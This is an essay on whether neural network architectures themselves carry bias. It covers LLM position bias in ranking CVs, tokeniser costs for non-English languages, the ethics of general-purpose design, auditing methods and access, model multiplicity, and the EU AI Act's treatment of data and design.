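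*Utility Engineering* (2025) offers a rival explanation in which the design plays little part. It argues that a model that must choose between two options it values equally learns to express its indifference by always picking, say, the first. As this would suggest, averaging a model's answers over both orders predicted its other choices better. Order effects were also rarer in larger models. Vohra and Ravikiran's results partly fit this explanation, because their models always declared a tie between candidates with identical files when allowed to. But indifference can't easily explain why Roy and colleagues' models so often failed to choose a clearly better candidate who came first. Position bias also isn't obviously fading as models improve, since *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* reports stronger position biases in newer models than in their predecessors.

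The experiments show that the order of the CVs affects who gets chosen. We can't tell from them how much of this effect comes from the architecture, because none of the studies retrained a model on the same text with a different attention mask and then gave it the CVs.

### Shuffled lists and alphabetical lists

Whatever its cause, a preference for one place in a list becomes a disparity between groups only if the groups tend to occupy different places. Suppose a model chooses the first of two equally good candidates with probability f. Candidates from group E compete against candidates from group L, and the E candidate comes first in a proportion p of the pairs. Group E then wins with probability

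pf + (1 − p)(1 − f)

and subtracting L's chance of winning from E's gives a gap of

(2p − 1)(2f − 1)

The first factor describes how the employer orders the list, and the second describes the model's position bias. If either factor is zero, there is no gap.

With Rozado's figure of 63.5% for f, the results are as follows.

| Order of the list | E comes first | E wins | L wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 50% | 50% | 50% |
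| Alphabetical, surnames partly separate the groups | 70% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| Alphabetical, surnames fully separate the groups | 100% | 63.5% | 36.5% |

The model is the same in every row and uses only the candidates' places in the list. When the list is shuffled, its choice between equally qualified candidates is random and harms neither group. When the list is alphabetical, people from group L repeatedly lose jobs for which they are just as qualified. That is systematic and unfair, so it meets Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of bias. Alphabetical order can separate ethnic groups this way in practice, as it did for the Toronto pupils whose surnames began with Z.

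Other sort orders may cause similar problems. Sorting applicants by date of application could help those who hear about jobs early through friends in the company. Sorting them by their score from an earlier screening would let the model add to any disparity that the screening produced.

Shuffling the CVs stops position bias from favouring one group over another, but a model with this bias will still sometimes reject the better candidate because of where their CV falls in the list. An employer could shuffle the list several times and combine the answers, or have the model score each CV separately.

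Because the formula is a product, the tilt is only a disposition of the architecture. An employer's sorting rule determines whom it hurts. If an employer sorted in reverse alphabetical order, the same model would favour group L. In this respect the causal mask resembles the clinic's network with no hidden layer, whose errors fell on whichever group was smaller.

### The price of a sentence in Bengali

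The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens before the network receives it, can put particular groups at a disadvantage whatever the order of a list.

Most tokenisers use some version of byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a large sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers chose. If the most frequent remaining English pair occurs 900 times in the sample and the most frequent Bengali pair 60 times, the procedure merges the English pair first. As a result, common English words become single tokens, while words in languages that are rare in the sample stay split into several.

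Researchers measure how a tokeniser's output differs between languages by translating the same content into each one and counting the tokens. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that, with every tokeniser, English needed the fewest tokens of the languages it tested. Bengali needed 1.56 times as many as English with GPT-4o's tokeniser and about 4.5 times as many with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Script does not fully explain the differences, because Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet and needed the most tokens with GPT-4o's tokeniser.

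A tokeniser that is good for one language may be bad for another. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that languages in the Ethiopic script need 7.36 times as many tokens as English with o200k_base, the tokeniser that GPT-4o uses, but only 2.47 times as many with Gemma 4's. For N'Ko, a West African script, changing the tokeniser barely changed the number of tokens. Even close relatives of English can need more tokens. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites earlier work by Petrov and colleagues in which some European languages needed about 50% more than English.

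Extra tokens cost money because companies usually charge per token. They also use up the model's context, the amount of text it can handle at once. If a model can take 100,000 tokens, it has room for only as much Bengali text as would take about 22,000 tokens in English, because Bengali needs 4.5 times as many. Extra tokens also make answers slower.

Tokenisers may also make a network's answers worse, but this is less certain. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared ten models on 16 African languages and found that accuracy tended to be lower where words broke into more tokens. In the strongest cases, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of up to 18.5 percentage points. However, the association was statistically significant in only about half of the comparisons. The lower accuracy may also have another cause, since languages that are rare in the tokeniser's sample are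 usually rare in the network's training text too. To separate the two causes, a team would have to train the same network on the same text with two different tokenisers.

### Architecture, data or neither

The tokeniser is a separate program that runs before the network, so it is not part of the architecture if architecture means the network's layers, connections and operations. But it resembles part of the network's design, because designers fix it before they train the network and its vocabulary sets the size of the network's first and last layers.

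The tokeniser also looks like data, because its list of merges comes from counting a sample of text. A sample with more Bengali would have produced more Bengali tokens. But the merging rule matters too. *The Invisible Language Tax* describes parity-aware byte-pair encoding, which picks merges to favour the languages it compresses worst. With this rule, Bengali would get more tokens even from the same sample.

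Some models take raw bytes as input instead of using learned merges. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) says this eliminates the disparity between languages but makes sequences longer. For many languages outside Europe, however, a disparity remains, because UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Bengali one. This disparity comes from a technical standard that was not written for language models.

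A tokeniser is probably best classed as neither architecture nor data. It is a small trained model with its own data, its own objective (merge frequent pairs first) and its own design choices, such as vocabulary size. Its bias, like that of the larger model, depends on both data and design.

This classification matters for LeCun's test, which was to retrain exactly the same system on data from Senegal. If a company retrained a network that uses Mistral's tokeniser only on Bengali text, the network would probably get much better at Bengali, but each sentence would still take as many tokens as before. To change that, the company would have to replace the tokeniser, which many people would consider part of "the same system".

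## Whether ethical duties attach to a general-purpose design

A company that trains a language model also chooses its tokeniser, so a Bengali speaker who pays more than an English speaker for the same sentence can blame the company. It is less clear whether they have any complaint against the inventors of byte-pair encoding or the transformer, who had no particular customer or price in mind.

The makers of a general-purpose design may have an ethical duty to explain what they knew about its likely effects and why they went ahead. Whether they have this duty is a separate question from whether the design is biased, although in 2020 many people argued as if the first depended on the second.

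Whether a design is biased does not settle whether its designer owes the public an explanation. Suppose a laboratory designs a network that recognises people by their walk, from cameras too far away to show a face. It works equally well for every group, so nobody could call it biased. But the laboratory still owes the public an explanation, because a government could use the network to identify everybody at a protest. The student whose program chose a network's layers at random for an exercise is in a different position. If trained on faces, that network might do worse on women than other designs do, so it may well be biased in the dispositional sense. But the student owes nobody an explanation, because nobody is going to train it.

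### Where are the values in a blueprint?

The view that technology is neutral, and that only its uses are good or bad, is popular outside philosophy. Heyndels notes that explicit defences by philosophers are hard to find, and that the one clear exception is Joseph Pitt's *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”* (2014).

Pitt takes a value to be somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates action. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument like this:

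1. Objects contain values in a non-trivial sense only if people can identify those values from the objects.
2. Nobody can do that.
3. So objects contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

For premise 2, Pitt imagines the blueprint of an overpass and asks the reader to point to the value. One number gives the height of the bridge and another the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt asks why the first should be a human value and the second not. Pitt also asks whose values an object would contain, since a university's football stadium may mean prestige to the university's president and a career to the players. The "trivial sense" comes from Rudner's point about considering how serious a mistake would be. Engineers do this, but so does everyone who makes a decision, so the point isn't specific to technology.

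A transformer's blueprint seems to fit Pitt's argument even better than a bridge's does, because it lists layers, widths and a mask, and makes no reference to people.

Pitt's overpass is the best-known example in Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). According to Winner, Robert Moses, who built much of New York's road system, made some 200 overpasses on Long Island too low for buses. This kept poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from the parks and beaches. If that is right, the bridges enforced a policy without any guard or driver having to know about it.

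### How good is the bridge story?

Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traces it to two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, told Caro that Moses had given the order. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, noticed the low bridges decades later and measured a clearance of eleven feet at the kerb. Koppelman seems to have inferred Moses's motive from the height, so the direct evidence for it is Shapiro's memory.

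Joerges also argues that Moses did not need low bridges to keep buses out, because almost all American parkways banned commercial vehicles, including buses. People could reach the beaches by other roads, and a railway had served Long Island since 1877. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, points to a 1937 timetable with several daily bus routes from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach.

The bridges are low, however. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, compared the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on three other parkways of the 1920s. The eastbound clearance on Moses's road averages 2.73 metres, against 3.08 and 3.13 metres on two of the others, according to figures reproduced in The Daily Parker's *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (2017). This weakens Joerges's explanation, because the ban on buses applied to those roads too,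 but it doesn't establish the motive. The Manhattan Institute adds that most of the people excluded by low bridges in the late 1920s and 1930s would have been working-class whites.

I would not rely much on this example. Moses may have intended what Winner describes, but buses reached the beach anyway, and the bridges can't have been the main reason it stayed white.

Even if every detail were true, the bridges would exclude people only in some societies. Without rejecting Winner's argument, Brey (1998) argues in *The Politics of Computer Systems and the Ethics of Design* that the bridges' political properties depend on who owns cars and how tall the buses are. Pitt mentions that manufacturers might have responded with lower buses. For Pitt this counts against finding values in the bridge, while on Brey's view it means that an injustice can be corrected by changing either the object or its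 surroundings.

### The same test on a transformer

Under Miller's test, an object embodies values if it has physical features that are needed to perform a value-laden function well and that have no other reasonable justification. Miller's example is a city bench with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. The last condition matters most, because such features can have other justifications. Bars can also help an old person stand up, and a low bridge is cheaper than a high one. Miller assumes for the sake of argument that Winner's history of the low bridges is correct, and the bridges pass the test only on that assumption.

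The transformer does not pass Miller's test for embodying a value. Google researchers introduced the design in 2017 for translation, where attention lets a network connect a verb to a subject far away in the sentence. Biologists use it to model proteins, because distant parts of a chain can touch once the molecule folds. The same operation helps a surveillance system match faces. Each feature of the design therefore has a good justification unrelated to surveillance. This does not prove that the transformer is neutral, because Miller's test gives a sufficient condition for embodying a value, not a necessary one. But it puts the burden of naming a particular value on those who say the design carries one.

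Winner, as Miller reports him, holds that political features may belong to a whole type of technology or only to particular examples of it. Even on Winner's account, Moses's overpasses do not make bridges in general racist. Likewise, a company that trains a transformer to pick out members of an ethnic minority in street camera footage has built a particular system with an obvious political purpose, but we learn little from it about transformers in general. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) extend the discussion from the bridges to social media algorithms, which are also particular systems with owners and aims.

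Winner also thought that some technologies require, or at least suit, a particular social order, and gave nuclear power as an example. This may be the more promising objection to the transformer. The design arguably suits a concentrated industry, because few companies can afford the data centres that the largest models need. But it does not require such an industry, since students train small transformers on a single machine. Industry concentration is also a different problem from bias against a group.

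### Does neutrality let designers off?

The think tank IEET observes that the neutrality thesis comforts inventors and engineers because it seems to absolve them of the bad effects of what they make. I don't think it does, because even if only people's choices can be good or bad, designing and publishing something is such a choice. Pitt defends neutrality partly to stop people from blaming machines for what they themselves do. Miller answers that people also use neutrality to excuse themselves, as when arms dealers say they only supply neutral tools.

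LeCun's remark about engineers raises the same issue without the metaphysics. He wrote that the consequences of bias are "considerably more dire in a deployed product than in ...". This is hard to deny as a statement about where harm happens, since a face matcher turns nobody away at a passport gate until it is used. But it does not follow that only the people closest to the harm should think about it.

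In a tweet that The Gradient reproduces, Isbell says that blaming the data moves responsibility away from the designer of an algorithm, and so makes it harder for the engineer even to understand the implications of later decisions. This argument is partly about information. An engineer who downloads a network cannot allow for an assumption that its designer never noticed or wrote down, so giving engineers all the responsibility makes them less able to fulfil it.

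Other replies appealed to professional duty. Birna van Riemsdijk pointed out that the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics applies to all computing professionals, including researchers. Michael Rovatsos compared biased methods to CFCs, the refrigerator gases that damaged the ozone layer. Once people knew about the damage, he said, they did not leave the problem to refrigerator manufacturers.

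The comparison works well for harms that a design causes in every product that uses it. A CFC molecule damages ozone whichever refrigerator it leaks from. The causal mask's tilt towards early tokens is also present in every model that uses the mask, but the employer who decides the order in which a model reads CVs is better placed than the mask's inventor to prevent the tilt from harming a group of applicants.

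One defender of LeCun said that researchers need flawed datasets to compare their results with earlier work, and are not responsible for every later use as long as they note the flaw. That seems right, but it implies that they have a duty to note the flaw.

### Foresight, cheap changes and last chances

If designers have duties beyond this, those duties need a stronger basis than the fact that somebody later used the design badly. If later misuse were enough, the inventor of multiplication would be responsible for its misuse in finance.

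The most obvious basis for an ethical duty on designers is foreseeable use. The researchers who designed the transformer in 2017 could foresee bad translations but hardly the ranking of job applicants. Arriagada-Bruneau argues that the ethical consequences of AI systems are rarely foreseeable at the design stage, so scrutiny has to continue afterwards. This weakens the case against the original inventors. It does not weaken the case against people who revise the design now, because anyone who proposes a new form of attention in 2026 knows that employers use language models to compare CVs.

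Brey argues that a technology's effects are very hard to forecast when they depend on the responses of many different people. A disadvantage to the person using it is easier to forecast, because the user is the only main unknown. Bengali users face this kind of disadvantage when their sentences need more tokens, and a designer can find it by counting tokens before training anything.

Foreseeing misuse does not by itself create more than a fairly modest duty. Miller argues that if a technology is neutral, an engineer who expects misuse must weigh it against the good uses, so the expected misuse is a weaker reason not to build the technology than inherent evil would be. The transformer's good uses, such as translation and protein research, count heavily in its favor. Someone who foresees a harm but cannot remove it from the design may therefore still be right to publish, with a warning.

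A duty to change the design also requires the power to change it at reasonable cost. Miller gives the example of the New York subway, which its builders could have made accessible to people with disabilities. Doing so now would mean digging up much of it and moving the pipes and cables. Architectures also become harder to change. Before training, a researcher can replace a layer by editing a few lines of code. Afterwards, a company has to train the model again, and other people have already built products on the old one.

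Early changes take little effort only if the designer knows what to change. It would be unreasonable to require a graduate student to run a search as demanding as the one by Dooley and colleagues. Measuring a known problem takes far fewer resources, so expectations for it can reasonably rise. Miller notes that Olympic judges once decided sprints by eye, and that photo-finish cameras became required soon after they became available. Public test sets with group labels may have raised expectations for face recognition in a similar way.

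PULSE's makers used faces as a proof of concept and said that the method might work on almost anything, including medical and astronomical images. The critic Fabian Offert asked why, in that case, they had used faces. They could very easily have demonstrated the method on other images, without making a tool that redraws people.

The last consideration is whether anyone can fix the problem later. Under Brey's principles, a system is unjust if some users get significantly less from it than others and have no alternative without serious sacrifice, and someone then has a duty to redesign the system or its surroundings. An employer can shuffle the order of CVs, and a border agency can buy a different face-matching system. But a Bengali speaker who uses a company's model over the internet cannot replace its tokeniser, and neither can an app developer who pays for access to the model.

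But the company can. In this example all three considerations point to the company that trains the model: it can count the tokens, it can choose another tokeniser before training, and its customers can't. They count much less against the inventors of byte-pair encoding, since anyone who trains a model is free to use something else. This is why I think "designer" is too broad a word for the debate. Whoever publishes a general design owes users what they know about its limits, and whoever fixes it in a model that others cannot alter owes them more. (What the law requires of such companies is a separate matter.)

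### What a conference can ask for

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required authors to include a statement of their work's potential broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and its future consequences for society, both good and bad. Authors who thought this did not apply to their work could say so. In theoretical papers, some authors did, while others expressed a general hope that better understanding would lead to better systems.

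In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which includes questions about harm to society as well as proofs, code and data. According to the 2025 version, many papers are foundational and have no particular application, but authors should point out a harm if there is a direct path to it. For example, someone who improves image generators might mention faked pictures, but someone who finds a better general method for training neural networks need not.

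That is a sensible line, though it would have let the transformer through with perhaps a sentence about translation.

Machine learning researchers have written little about harm when not required to. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane and colleagues (2022) studied 100 highly cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and recorded what each paper presented as a merit of its work. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89% and efficiency in 84%. Only 15% connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed its potential for harm.

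These figures describe how influential authors justify their work. They support Isbell's worry about information, because an engineer who read those papers would have learned a great deal about accuracy and almost nothing about who might be worse off. They don't show that the designs in those papers are biased, or whether the 2020 rule helped, since all the papers predate it.

The usual objection to impact statements is that, for abstract work, they are guesswork. Someone who proves that a training procedure converges knows no more than anyone else about what people will build with it, so a conference that requires a statement will get either boilerplate or far-fetched speculation. I think this objection is largely correct about predictions of use, and Arriagada-Bruneau's point about foresight supports it.

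This argument is much weaker against a duty to report what a design does. The bias a causal mask introduces can be calculated, and a team that proposes a face recognition network can publish its error rates by group over several training runs. During the PULSE dispute, Reddit commenters suggested similar steps that would cost researchers no money: evaluating the method's undesirable biases, publishing them, and saying what would have to change before anyone used it in a product. Under such a rule, the paper with the convergence proof could legitimately leave the space blank because it would have nothing to report.

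## What an audit has to examine

An audit is a systematic check of a system, often by people outside the company that built it. The source of a bias determines what auditors should ask to see.

An auditor who inspected only the records of the clinic's 100 patients could not tell whether the network would misclassify group B, because that depends on whether the network has a hidden layer. Inspecting the dataset would be enough if bias lay only in the data. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a statistical method for this, which estimates the fairness of the population behind a training set and not of a particular model.

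If bias arises from the data, design, training and use together, an auditor can clear only the trained model and setting they tested. A face matcher may treat groups alike at one threshold but not at a stricter one, so an airport that changed the threshold would need a new audit.

If a tendency comes from a design, one test can cover every model that shares the design. Tokenisers can be tested this way, because all models with the same tokeniser split a Bengali sentence into the same number of tokens, whatever their training. Relying on one test is riskier for tendencies that training can change. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that compression made three language models give more stereotyped answers, but that one of them, Qwen2.5, stayed well below the level of stereotyping expected from random answers at every compression level tested. An auditor could not have safely judged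 the other two models from Qwen2.5's result.

In practice auditors combine several tests, which need different kinds of access.

| Test | Access it needs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the dataset | Training data | Which errors a network will make |
| Compare error rates by group | Outputs, and test cases with known answers and group labels | What causes a gap |
| Swap the order of inputs | Outputs | Who loses, unless the auditor knows how the user orders the list |
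| Retrain with another architecture or seed | Training data, training code and computing power | How the model already in use treats people |
| Compare a model before and after compression | Outputs of both versions, or the weights | Whether the original was fair |

Outside researchers usually see only outputs, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), while a company's own staff may see the whole training process. Some levels of access fall between these two. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists a model's weights separately from documents about its architecture and training. An auditor with only the weights can run and compress the model but cannot repeat its training.

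### How far outputs go

An auditor can often measure a gap between groups from outputs alone. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and simulated auditors who used 4 to 100 queries to estimate the difference between two groups' average predictions. When the program analysing the answers was reasonably large, more queries reduced the average error of the estimate by 4 to 10 percentage points. Seeing the numbers inside the classifier reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

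That makes sense, because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs. The main difficulty is sampling. If a system approves about half the people in each group and the auditor tests n people from each, the estimated gap has a standard error of

√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n)

With 50 people per group, that is 10 percentage points. An auditor who relies on simple averages needs 5,000 people per group to reduce it to one point, even with full access to the weights.

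The outputs also have to be genuine. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues imagined a developer who answers some queries with the model's response to a different, similar input. Auditors who saw only the predictions were no better than chance at detecting this, however many queries they made. Access to the classifier's internal numbers improved detection. So an auditor might reasonably accept outputs alone only if the company has no opportunity to tamper with them.

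To compare error rates between groups, an auditor needs the model's predictions, the right answers and each person's group, but many companies hold group labels for only some of their users. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) repeated audits under different patterns of missing labels. The conclusion about which method to choose flipped in 37.3% of cases when the underlying model was logistic regression, and in 41.1% when it was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Even when most labels were available, the figures were 20.1% and 30.4%.

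An auditor can test for order effects without group labels by showing a language model two CVs, reversing their order and checking whether the same candidate wins. Using this test, Roy and colleagues found that the stronger candidate did better when listed second. They also found that a model could change a CV's score without changing its recommendation to shortlist or reject. An auditor should therefore test the decision the employer uses, since a change in score may not affect any candidate. Roy and colleagues recommend a small pilot study for each kind of job, which an employer can run without the model maker's help.

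### A test set that hides the gap

Researchers commonly split a dataset at random into a training set and a test set. If 90% of the people in it are men, both sets will be about 90% men. Cherepanova and colleagues warn that in face identification, this shared imbalance can make a biased network look much fairer than it is.

When a face recognition network misidentifies a woman, it usually matches her to another woman, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake when the gallery it searches contains fewer women. Having few women in the test gallery can therefore cancel out the loss of accuracy caused by having few women in the training data.

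Suppose a network has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preferring any particular wrong woman to the right one, and a 1 in 2,000 chance of preferring any particular wrong man to the right one. With 150 women and 150 men in the gallery, it gets about 14% of women and 7% of men wrong. With 100 women and 200 men, the same network gets about 9% of each wrong, so the test shows no gap.

Cherepanova and colleagues' results for a 152-layer ResNet trained with the ArcFace loss follow this pattern. The table gives women's error rate as a multiple of men's.

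| People in training | Test with equal numbers | Test with the same mix as training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% men | 1.57 | 1.64 |
| 90% men | 2.70 | 1.46 |

Training on 90% men made the ratio on the balanced test much worse, but an auditor who used only the matched tests would conclude that it had made the network slightly fairer.

Matching can also increase a measured disparity instead of hiding it. With equal numbers of men and women but 80% of the photographs coming from men, the ratio was 3.23 on a balanced test and 6.02 on a matched one. In the matched test, each woman has fewer photographs in the gallery and so fewer correct matches to find, which adds to the disadvantage from training.

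A balanced gallery isn't always the right one. If a police force searches a collection of mugshots that is 90% men, a test using a gallery with the same mix may predict its errors quite well. But that test is misleading about how the network would perform on a different gallery, for example after the force added a large collection of driving licence photographs. It would be sensible to report the results of both the balanced and matched tests, along with the make-up of each gallery.

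### Retraining and compression

None of these tests can show whether another architecture would have done better. Finding out requires training one, with several runs of each design from different random seeds to allow for chance. In the speech experiment by Ginjala and colleagues, results with 460 hours of training data varied more between seeds than between designs in 23 of 30 combinations of speaker grouping and measure.

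Retraining does not replace a test of the deployed system either. The company's model came from one training run, and that model may be more or less fair than the average of ten new runs. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reviews three reasons why an audit's result may not hold: training might have produced a different model, the analyst might have made different choices, and the records might change. The analyst's choices could let a company select the most flattering result. In one analysis the paper cites, a single model's fairness scores varied widely with choices about design and evaluation.

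A comparison before and after compression is cheaper, because it needs no new training run. But it has to examine groups separately. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) defines the change for a group g as

ΔB_g = B_g(compressed model) − B_g(original model)

where B_g is the average preference for stereotyped answers on questions about that group. Suppose a model gives stereotyped answers to 50 of 100 questions about older people and 50 of 100 about younger people. After compression the numbers are 60 and 40. The total is still 100 out of 200, although the model has become worse for one group and better for the other.

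*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) covers 50 quantized models, whose weights are stored less precisely. Up to 21% of responses changed from biased to unbiased or the reverse while the overall bias score stayed the same. Bias rose by up to 18.6% for some groups and fell by up to 14.1% for others, and the pattern varied unpredictably between model families. Storing weights in 4 bits caused four to six times as many changes as storing them in 8. An audit therefore has to test the version the company releases, because results from the full model may not hold for a 4-bit version.

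### Equally accurate models

Many models can be about equally accurate for the same task, and some have much smaller disparities than others. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

A group's approval rate can change a lot with little effect on accuracy when some predictions are close to 50/50. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, 250 of them from group B, and refuses anyone with less than a 50% chance of repaying. Fifty applicants in group B have a 48% chance. Approving one of them is the right prediction 48% of the time and refusing is right 52% of the time, so approving all 50 adds an average of 50 × 0.04 = 2 mistakes. Accuracy falls by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and group B's approval rate rises by 20 points.

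Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, generalise this calculation. If p is a person's true chance of a positive outcome, changing the most accurate prediction for that person costs |2p − 1| of a correct answer on average. The set of nearly equally accurate models then contains every way of assigning yes or no to the N people in a dataset for which

(sum of |2p − 1| over the changed predictions) / N ≤ ε

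where ε is the accuracy the developer is willing to lose. To find the member of this set with the smallest gap in positive predictions, a program changes the cheapest predictions that reduce the gap until the gap closes or the tolerance runs out.

Dai and colleagues compared these models with randomly chosen ones on three standard datasets. On German credit records and on health records, a model could remove the gap while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy. On census incomes, the loss was slightly more than two points. A random member of the set usually had a much larger gap than the fairest one. They conclude that a model chosen for accuracy alone has an "extremely low chance" of being among the fairer ones, but give no exact figure. Looking at more candidates can help. With a two-point tolerance on the credit data, choosing the fairest of 40 random models would cut the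 gap by 46%.

A developer who trained one accurate model and never looked for others therefore can't claim that the model's disparity is necessary for its accuracy. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) discusses a responsibility to search for such alternatives, which also matters for a legal test described in the next section. To check for this search, an auditor would ask the developer for a list of the models it tried, with the accuracy and disparity of each. A developer can produce alternatives by changing the architecture or, more easily, the random seed.

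A search may find less than the full set offers, because the set includes assignments that no ordinary training method would produce, as Dai and colleagues point out. A random assignment also differs from a network trained with a random seed. The choice of model also affects individuals. The credit model that removed the gap changed the predictions of 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, so a borderline applicant might be approved under one model but not under another that is equally accurate.

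Prisons in Catalonia have used a scoring system called RisCanvi since 2009 to help assess whether inmates will reoffend. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built a much larger dataset and searched for simple scoring models within 1% of the best one they had found. For people released in 2019, the largest difference in error rates between groups was about 5 percentage points, compared with 15 for RisCanvi.

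Most of that improvement came from rebuilding the system rather than from the search for fairness. The models that Singh and Castillo had optimised for accuracy already had average gaps of 2.5 points in false positives and 5.9 in false negatives on the same people. The search produced less arbitrary results than one might fear. Two randomly chosen models from a pool of 78 agreed about a given person 91% of the time, even though they weighted the person's characteristics very differently.

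### When a vendor controls the model

Singh and Castillo could rebuild the system because they had the records and could train their own models. A customer who buys a finished product often can't change the model. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines this situation at a public college in Ontario, Canada. Colleges buy early warning systems that predict which students will not finish their programs, so that advisors can contact those students. The vendor chooses the features, the training data and the objective, and the college sees scores.

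The team could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a replacement from the college's records of 168,550 students and treated it as a black box. They tried six published methods for making predictions fairer without changing the model, and checked the results on 42,138 students.

One method almost closed a gap between women and men by making the system predict success for nearly every student. Among students who went on to succeed, the share whose success the system correctly predicted rose from 96.6% to 99.8% for women and from 93.1% to 99.5% for men. Among students who struggled, the share the system missed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre" because the numbers on the college's dashboard converge while more students go without help.

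Two other methods widened the gap they were supposed to narrow. As the team implemented them, both treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for 92% of them, against 76% of domestic students. One method raised the international students' rate to 96%. McConvey and colleagues describe international students as already advantaged on this measure, but a struggling student who is predicted to succeed gets no call from an advisor. The share of struggling international students who were predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 77%.

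An auditor could find all of this from outputs, student records and later outcomes, but only by checking both kinds of error. Very small groups would remain a problem. The test set contained 42 students whose gender was recorded as unknown. One method raised the share of successful students it recognised in this group from 66.7% to 72.2%, a difference of one student, but it also missed three more who were struggling.

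The auditor could not find out whether the vendor could have sold the college a better model. Moving a threshold mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Reducing both usually takes different features, more suitable data or another design, but the college cannot inspect the vendor's choices or try alternatives inside the product. Unless the contract gives it the right, the college also cannot ask which equally accurate models the vendor rejected.

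The percentages come from a stand-in for the real product, and McConvey and colleagues could not check how closely it resembles the original. The limits on what a customer can see do not depend on those percentages. The team recommends contracts that require vendors to disclose the make-up of the training data and the choice of features, provide regular audits, and allow retraining when the student population changes. They also cite evidence that audit rights often achieve little because the systems are complex and vendors do not fully cooperate.

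## What laws regulate: data, models, designs or uses

How much the law can help customers who cannot get answers from a vendor through a contract depends on where the law locates bias. Some laws cover training data, others are based on comparing results, and product liability can depend on whether a safer design was possible. None of the laws discussed here treats an untrained architecture as something that can discriminate.

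### One network at a passport gate and in a crowd

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems mainly by their intended use. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of some regulated products, and systems meant for the uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, credit, policing and hiring.

Whether a face matcher is high-risk under the AI Act can depend on its use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text, in which Annex III includes systems that identify people at a distance by comparing them with a database. It excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, and its entry on border control excludes the verification of travel documents. A company could therefore use the same trained network to search crowds and to run passport gates,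 and only the crowd search would be high-risk. If the network recognised women less well than men, it would probably do so in both uses.

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models, the large models that other companies build on. It excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Under these rules, publishing the transformer in 2017 would not have required a statement about its effects, but a company that sells a hiring tool built on a transformer will have many obligations.

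### A duty about bias in an article about data

Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Article 10 sets rules for how providers of high-risk systems manage their training, validation and test data. They must examine the data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination, and address any they find. The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible.

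This is close to LeCun's position in 2020 and has the same weakness. The records of the clinic's 100 patients might well pass such an examination, but the network with no hidden layer would still fail on group B. Article 10 mentions "relevant design choices", but in a list of practices for managing data sets, so the phrase seems to mean choices about the data.

Other articles apply to the design. Article 9 requires providers to look for foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and to remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. If the high-risk rules covered the clinic's network, its provider would have to consider adding a layer, which is feasible. Article 15 requires a system to perform consistently. Article 13 requires instructions for deployers that include, when appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. A provider has these duties whether the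 problem came from the photographs or the layers.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" (Annex IV), including assumptions about the groups on whom the system will be used. Providers must also describe the "system architecture", which here means how the software components fit together. That could include a program that sorts CVs before a neural network processes them. Authorities can demand this documentation, but the public has no right to it under these provisions.

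For general-purpose models, Annex XI requires a record of the architecture, the number of parameters and the reasons for key design choices. It mentions bias only in its entry on data. Annex XII requires the model's provider to tell companies that build on the model its architecture, number of parameters and maximum input size, but not the reasons for the design or any results by group. Knowing that a model is a transformer with 70 billion parameters doesn't tell a maker of hiring software whether the model tends to choose the first CV it is given.

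### What the 2026 amendments postponed and changed

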